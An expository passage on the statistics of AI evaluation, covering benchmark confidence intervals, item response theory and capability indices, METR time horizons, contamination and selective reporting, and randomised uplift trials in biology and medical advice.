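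The effect was smaller for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 software projects, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. A standard correction, which resamples whole projects from the test itself, also did badly here. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project. Qiu instead estimates those differences from earlier public results. Ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new submission to within 3%, as long as the test covered at least two projects.

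The simple interval is also less accurate for small tests because it relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

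The formula's failures are easiest to see when scores are near 0 or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean there is no uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41, and the simple interval would run from 93% to an impossible 102%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays within 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. Each takes a few lines of code. The Wilson interval is about 87% to 99.6% for GPT-6 Astra's score and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, so a model that answers all 20 questions correctly could still have a true error rate of one in seven.

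More questions would help, but good ones can be very expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a test of contract reading whose 510 documents cost an estimated $2 million to label. Even in a large benchmark, each score rests on far fewer questions when evaluators report topics separately.

### What hierarchical models add

Advanced tests often have several layers, with repeated runs of each question, several questions in each task and several tasks in each subject. A hierarchical model estimates all the layers together. Suppose a test has 30 tasks with five questions each, and a system gets five out of five on one task but averages 60% on the others. A hierarchical model would estimate the system's score on that task at below 100%, because it also uses the results from the other tasks. Luettgau and colleagues developed their method for tests like this, where running the most advanced systems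 is expensive and there are few results.

NIST fitted hierarchical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but their uncertainty intervals were often narrower. The method also estimates how hard each question is, as item response theory does. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

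The method also separates a model's inconsistency on one question from differences in its accuracy between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were fairly consistent on each table question but did much better on some than on others, while on the arguments they more often changed their answer to the same question. A developer could look for what the hard table questions have in common. For the arguments, asking each question several times and taking the most common answer might help.

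The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for instance about how question difficulty varies. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and that these checks can expose problems with the benchmark. If the assumptions are wrong, a hierarchical model can give a narrow, misleading interval.

### How a score depends on the evaluator's assumptions

Jo and Wilson argue that even a plain average assumes a theory of capability, because it treats every question as equally informative. To show that the choice matters, they analysed their seven models' answers under four theories. One was average accuracy, and another was item response theory, which gives more credit for hard questions. In the other two, capability consists of separate skills, such as spelling and social reasoning, and each task requires a specified set of them.

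Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. The skill scores were less stable. In one version, recommending similar films was assumed to require social reasoning, so models that did badly on films got a low social-reasoning score. The other version added world knowledge as a further skill that could explain the same mistakes, and the same answers then produced markedly higher social-reasoning scores.

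A reader who saw only one of the two social-reasoning scores could not know this. Jo and Wilson recommend analysing the results under more than one plausible theory and reporting where the conclusions differ. They don't claim that either version is correct. The experiment used small models and simple tasks, but the problem would also arise with a larger model, because researchers would still decide which skills a task requires.

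### How averages hide unreliability

Many uses of AI require a model to be right every time, and an average score is a poor measure of that. Kelly and colleagues at Google built a test of 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four closely related versions. They ran 18 models on every question six times, without tools.

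The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, which meant answering all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

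Some of the drop is expected, because any model that makes mistakes is more likely to make at least one in 16 tries than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given it a perfect family about 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). The actual figure was 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Retrying would rarely have helped, since its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was 97.9%, barely above its single-try score. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions on which its answers varied.

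The wrong answers were often hard to predict from similar questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. A company that tried one of those three before buying would have been falsely reassured. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

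Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of mostly older models had failed, so the test contains far more traps than ordinary requests do. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because people tried only one of the 16 versions in each family, and they were right 91% of the time on a single attempt.

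The ranking is also less certain than it looks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% (±4.3 points) and second-placed GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9% (±5.2). Treating the two results as independent gives an interval of roughly −1 to +12 points for the difference, which includes zero. A paired comparison of their results on each item might give an interval narrow enough to separate them.

### Documenting the test settings

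Readers can judge these errors only if evaluators record how they ran the test. NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on this, and acknowledges in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers three stages of an evaluation: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

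Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state what a higher score should mean, which skills the tasks share, which conditions they held fixed or averaged over, and whether other theories lead to the same conclusions. Miller would also have them report the number of questions and groups, the standard errors, and the paired differences between models.

Kelly and colleagues provide an example of a fairly full record. They list the number of runs, the reasoning effort for each model, the absence of tools and the instructions to the judge, and they say that they count a refusal as a failure. If they had counted refusals and answers cut off by a length limit as correct, Claude Opus 5.5's score on whole families would have risen from 63.0% to 67.4%.

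A model from another company also checked the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second model reviewed only the answers the judge had marked wrong, and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. The check therefore can't show how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

### What precision can't fix

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, adding more questions to BBQ wouldn't separate fairness from reading ability. Batalis gives an example from biology. An evaluation may show that a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but this isn't direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Testing the model on more protocols would make the score more precise without changing what it measures.

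A statistically significant difference also isn't necessarily important to a buyer. An improvement of two percentage points would give a clinic chain with 100,000 cases a year 2,000 more correct answers, which might justify a higher price, but someone planning a holiday wouldn't notice it. Better statistics may not change decisions either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for analysing small tests, raises the possibility that users would ignore even well-calculated uncertainty, but includes no user study to test this.

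The hardest assumption to defend is that the test questions are a random sample of the ones that matter. Miller's larger population of questions is hypothetical, and designers rarely draw theirs at random from what patients or customers ask. The confidence interval therefore leaves out the difference between performance on the test and performance in use, which can be far larger than the sampling error. With 10,000 test questions, the made-up medical chatbot's score of 95% would have a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, even though only about half of its patients had a good outcome.

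## Ranking models and placing them on a common scale

A clinic chain choosing between two chatbots needs to know which one is better, even if it can't tell how often each will be right with its own patients. A test can rank the two correctly even when both scores are misleading. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks this is why benchmarks have been useful. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts the usual complaints, including that developers game the tests and that results don't carry over to the real world. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet and competed over the same questions for years. Hardt asks why the field made so much progress when this should have ruined the tests.

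Hardt's answer comes mostly from image recognition. For much of the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and many first tried out ideas on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Models rank in largely the same order on both, and their ImageNet ranking holds up well on many other datasets. Accuracy carries over poorly, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing benchmarks offer other scientists.

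His group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the two matched only in size and number of classes. People had carefully curated ImageNet, while the group chose ImageNot's pictures from a messy web crawl using only their captions. The group then trained the best-known ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount.

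Bad data also affects rankings less than it affects measurements of accuracy. A wrong label in the answer key tends to lower every model's score, so it can leave their order unchanged. Hardt's group proved that, when annotators are unreliable, collecting only one label per picture is best for ranking models. It would be a poor way to measure a single model's true accuracy.

### What language models changed

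The model designs compared on ImageNet were all trained on the same images. Companies train language models on huge collections of web text, so an evaluator doesn't know which models have already been trained on material like the test. Hardt compares a model that has to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. His remedy is to train every model briefly on the same task-specific data before the test. This is practical for models that anyone can download, but for others an outside evaluator needs the company's help. A buyer may also care more about the model as sold than about the model after extra training.

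Language models also do many tasks, so leaderboards combine many results into one ranking. Hardt points out that this is a voting problem, with tasks as the voters, and that no voting system is perfect. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Two weak models then join the ranking. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B still averages 1.67 and takes first place, even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt says that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that rankings are more sensitive to such additions when the tasks are more varied.

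His last worry is that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Statisticians can use a small number of human grades to correct the biases of language-model judges. But when the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would. Making the questions harder as models improve isn't guaranteed to solve this either, since his group proved that progress on such "dynamic" benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

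### Putting models and questions on one scale

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how much better one model is than another. A government needs to know this to judge whether AI progress has sped up, or how far one country's models trail another's. It also needs to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, because benchmarks saturate too quickly for models released a few years apart to share many useful ones.

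Exam boards have a similar problem with students who sit different papers, and they use item response theory to solve it. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The slope, a, controls how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The two parameters in the name are D and a, which describe the question.

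Suppose an easy question has a difficulty of −1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of answering the easy question correctly (1 / (1 + e^−2)) and a 27% chance on the hard one (1 / (1 + e^1)). A better model with an ability of 2 has chances of 95% and 50%. The hard question separates the two models by 23 points and the easy one by only 7, which is why a saturated test does so little to show which model is better. If the hard question had a slope of 2, the gap on it would be 38 points.

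The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describe the original method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which DeepMind funded. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, so the method relies on overlaps. If one model took only an old test and another took only a new one, the scores of a third model that took both show how much harder the new test is. The first two models can then share a scale.

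Epoch AI now describes an index built from 41 benchmarks. A Bayesian method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, and gives each model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other position relative to those two.

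The index can also convert a model's position back into expected scores. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. As a model rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same improvement would therefore look much larger to someone who followed only ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's abilities, but they used one for simplicity and checked how well it predicted actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Another analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern in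 addition to general ability, labeled "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the index, since the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, even if the questions stayed the same. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

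*General capability* raises the more basic objection that benchmark results may show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. The index's evenly spaced units depend on the assumption that scores follow this particular S-curve. A differently shaped curve could keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them, which could undermine any claim that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI responds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that usefulness or danger won't necessarily rise evenly with the score.

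### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids arbitrary units by measuring task difficulty in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The idea comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

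Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the steps. METR has people with relevant skills do the tasks and records how long they take, and then has each model try each task about eight times. Finally it fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. This is the item response formula with log time in place of difficulty, and it simplifies to:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

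Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and b is the slope. A model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on about 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. For 80% reliability, a user would have to limit it to tasks of about 24 minutes or less. So a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete four-hour tasks, and it doesn't measure how long the model itself runs.

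Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

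METR published another update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

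METR (2026) puts the error in its older horizons at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models, so a 10% or 20% lead over the previous best model means little. Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

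The choice of curve also affects the estimates. METR (2026) found that, for recent models, reasonable alternatives could cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% or double the 80% horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the curve's shape from the data. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

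The human times are another weak point, because METR's standard analysis treats them as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with various allowances for error. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But it could be wrong too if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. For now, the estimated speed of progress looks more trustworthy than any one model's time horizon, much as Hardt found rankings more trustworthy than scores.

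### Does a single scale fit the data?

Ho and colleagues found that a model's index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Both may measure the same general ability, but scores can also rise together for other reasons. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, reading, arithmetic and running speed would be strongly correlated, because older children do better at all three.

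Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a language model's size affects its benchmark scores much as a child's age affects test scores. He applied factor analysis, a method from psychology that looks for a few hidden causes behind many scores, to results from a public leaderboard of open models. A single factor dominated, but it mostly tracked each model's number of parameters. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance.

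*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release dates in place of model size, which companies now rarely publish for their best models. The data come from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, covering 421 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Four of these were "economic" benchmarks such as GDPval, which imitate paid work. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

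One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date from every score lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, though with so few models the drop could have been due to chance. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set, so this test doesn't support the assumption that the leaderboard's economic columns measure a separate talent for office work.

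Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance. It appeared only with linear methods, which predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. Zhu recommends continuing to publish the separate scores beside the overall index. This seems right, since the index captures most of the differences between models and the separate scores are easy to include.

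Neither study settles why the scores rise together. Epoch AI considers whether models have a general ability resembling IQ or companies work on every popular domain before each release, for example by buying training data for each one. A general ability should carry over to skills that nobody has trained or tested, while work on separate domains might not. The index would look the same in both cases.

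### Training on the test and choosing the best result

Any cheating or luck in the underlying scores affects all of these scales. Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, so that the model can partly recall answers instead of working them out. The usual defence is to keep questions private, and METR has published only about 15% of its tasks. But a developer can also train hard on the style of a popular test without seeing its questions. Epoch AI uses the term "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which scores overstate the abilities they are supposed to measure. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for tests in this way more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the closed ones.

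Contamination may damage rankings less than it damages scores. Zhu cites his own study of a price index for AI built from benchmark scores. When he removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6. These results are reassuring for choosing a model but much less so for measuring the rate of progress. Removing the flagged benchmarks also wouldn't reveal a problem that affected all of the benchmarks.

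Companies can also choose which results the public sees. Kearns cites *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, which showed that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. This can happen even if every vote is genuine. If a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, each rated with a standard error of 8 points, and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 12 points too high on average. A rival that enters one version has no such advantage. Rating the winning version on new votes alone would remove the advantage.

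Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. It therefore adds results from its own tests and from independently run leaderboards, which are published whether or not they favor the developer. This limits cherry-picking but doesn't correct for models trained to do well on the same popular tests, whoever runs them.

### What a policymaker can conclude from a position on the scale

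A common scale is useful for measuring general progress. In late 2025 the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another. At that pace, the tenth-best model was four or five months behind the leader. Officials can use such estimates to judge whether export controls are preserving a lead, or how soon a rival could match a dangerous model, provided the trailing models' scores aren't inflated.

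The scale can also help detect when AI progress accelerates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and cites their progress on Epoch AI's index. Ho and colleagues tested their own method for detecting such changes on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change in speed. METR's estimate doesn't rely on that method, and it also draws on Anthropic's internal data. A regulator should want that kind of supporting evidence before acting on an apparent acceleration in the index.

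A model's general index can be a poor guide to a particular danger. A specialised hacking model might have a low general index and still be able to break into a hospital's network. Epoch AI publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which includes tests that the general one leaves out, and it would make more sense for a law on AI-assisted hacking to set its threshold on that index.

Time horizons are the easiest of these figures to misuse, because they are expressed in hours of work and can be mistaken for a measure of the ability to do whole jobs. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's established tasks were self-contained and easy to check, while office work often depends on other people and on finding out what needs doing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google had published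 on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap must come from differences between the tasks, but a labour ministry that used the extrapolated figure for planning would be relying on the wrong tasks.

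## Running trials with people who use the system

A clinic chain can use a ranking to learn which of two chatbots is better, but someone has to watch patients use them to find out whether patients would do better with either one than with a web search.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies testing for dangerous uses of AI should measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Benchmarks don't involve users. When companies do bring people in, they mostly have them grade a model's answers, as Google did when it asked experts to judge replies to 50 questions related to weapons. Red teamers usually stop once a model produces harmful text, so nobody learns whether a user could act on the text or could have found the same thing with a search engine.

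The same kind of trial can measure benefits. Researchers have run them on teaching, on political persuasion and on the productivity of software developers.

### Random assignment and two ways to express uplift

Suppose the clinic chain compares patients who choose the chatbot with patients who telephone. The chatbot users may be younger and healthier, so they might have done better anyway. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a group that gets the chatbot (the treatment group) or one that doesn't (the control group). With enough patients, the groups will be similar on average in age, health and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If their results then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot.

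Say 50% of the control group and 60% of the chatbot group choose the right kind of care. Uplift is 10 percentage points if the researchers express it as a difference. They can also express it as a ratio:

U = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

Here U is 1.2. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so different tasks are easier to compare. But it can mislead. A rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift that helps 4 people in 100, while a rise from 50% to 90% is only a 1.8-fold uplift but helps 40. If 60% of the control group already succeed, the ratio can't go above 1.67 however good the model is.

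If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, but that would be hasty in a small trial. Anthropic has run a trial with eight people per group, and if none of eight people succeed, their true success rate could still be about 30%. Publishing each group's success rate and size avoids most of these problems.

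Some researchers dislike the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 recommendations for such trials, points out that the word implies improvement, though an AI system can also make people worse at a task. Organisations also use the word to mean different things. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it for help given to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the gain from one model version to the next.

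Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone as well as with people. If the model does better alone, a developer might gain more from improving the interface than from improving the model.

### What the control group can use

Measured uplift depends on the control group as much as on the model. If the control group had no tools, the measured uplift would include everything a search engine could have done. Researchers therefore usually let the control group use the web, but it has become hard to do this without also giving them access to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI-written answers, and that participants may use a chatbot at home or get help from a friend in the other group.

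This kind of leak makes uplift look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the clinic chain's control group secretly used the chatbot and gained as much from it as the treatment group did, the control group's success rate would rise from 50% to 52%, and the measured uplift would fall from 10 points to 8. Where people work or study together, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests assigning everyone in a team or class to the same group. It also recommends fixing the model version, so that an update during the trial doesn't change what is being tested.

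What counts as a fair control also changes over time. Many patients already have a general chatbot on their phones, so the clinic chain may care more about whether its product beats that chatbot than whether it beats a web search without AI. A government worried about weapons may still want the comparison with a web search, to learn what AI as a whole has changed.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

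Two teams reported in 2026 on whether language models help novices with biology that could be misused. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems that could be solved at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Ten novices with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with language models and without them. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, either with models or without. Everyone could search the web, and those working with models could use several of the leading ones from mid-2025.

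Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they grow faster than the success rate. The ratio of 17% to 5% is about 3.4, still a large uplift.

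The assisted novices did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that experts tried, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models alone often scored higher than the people using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. About 83% of the assisted participants tried to check what the models told them, but novices have difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

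This study has weaknesses. The ten novices who alternated between conditions did so in a fixed order, without random assignment. Most people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to trust that the control group didn't cheat, but it may also have given people less reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model to help.

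*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their plan before it began. They blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

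The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

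Other results look better for the models. The group using them had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a higher share of that group reached the step. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

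The two studies used much the same generation of models, so newer AI can't explain why their results differed. The difference in tasks is a likelier explanation. On a written question, a novice can copy the model's answer and get full marks. In the laboratory, people had to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something was going wrong. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. People using the models submitted a first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

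One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. On the only set of tasks where the models didn't help, everyone had received the key research paper in advance, and the control group scored 58% while the novices using models scored 53%. Much of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping novices find information, which is a smaller part of laboratory work.

The comparison is uncontrolled, because the participants, subjects and scoring all differed. It would be more convincing if the same people answered written questions about each laboratory task before attempting it. For now, a large uplift on written biology tasks is a poor basis for predicting a similar uplift in laboratory work, including in estimates of risk.

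### Chatbots and medical decisions

Like the made-up patient who told a chatbot about his heartburn but not his pills, real people sometimes leave out details that matter. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a trial of chatbots for medical advice with 1,298 adults in the UK, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026). Participants were asked to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. They chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

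Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

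Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find out why the models' knowledge did not always reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Users had often left out important symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

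Accuracy fell further between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users had to choose among them. Part of this second drop comes from the scoring, because one correct condition was enough for an answer to count as correct and users listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The gap of about 12 points in choosing the right care is probably a better guide to what would happen to patients.

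Bean and colleagues also gave the models a cheaper test, 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of those scores are based on as few as six questions for a condition, so the weak relation is partly noise. The clinic chain would like to know whether chatbots that do better on exams tend to do better with patients, but three models are too few to show that.

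The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right care 57% of the time, both well above the rates for real people. Their results also varied far less, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right care either every time or never. The simulations only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real users would choose the right care, and didn't predict those in which they would name a relevant condition.

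This is a problem for tests such as ImpactBench, in which a language model plays the user. A newer model might imitate patients better than GPT-4o did, but showing that would require results from real patients.

The trial has limits. People acting out a headache may type less carefully than people who have one, and people with real symptoms could check them when the chatbot asked a question. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search already works fairly well. Today's models are also much stronger than those of 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they don't know whether users would benefit or whether the gap would widen.

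### A diagnostic system and simulated cases

MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors, is a recent example of such progress. It asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for general doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

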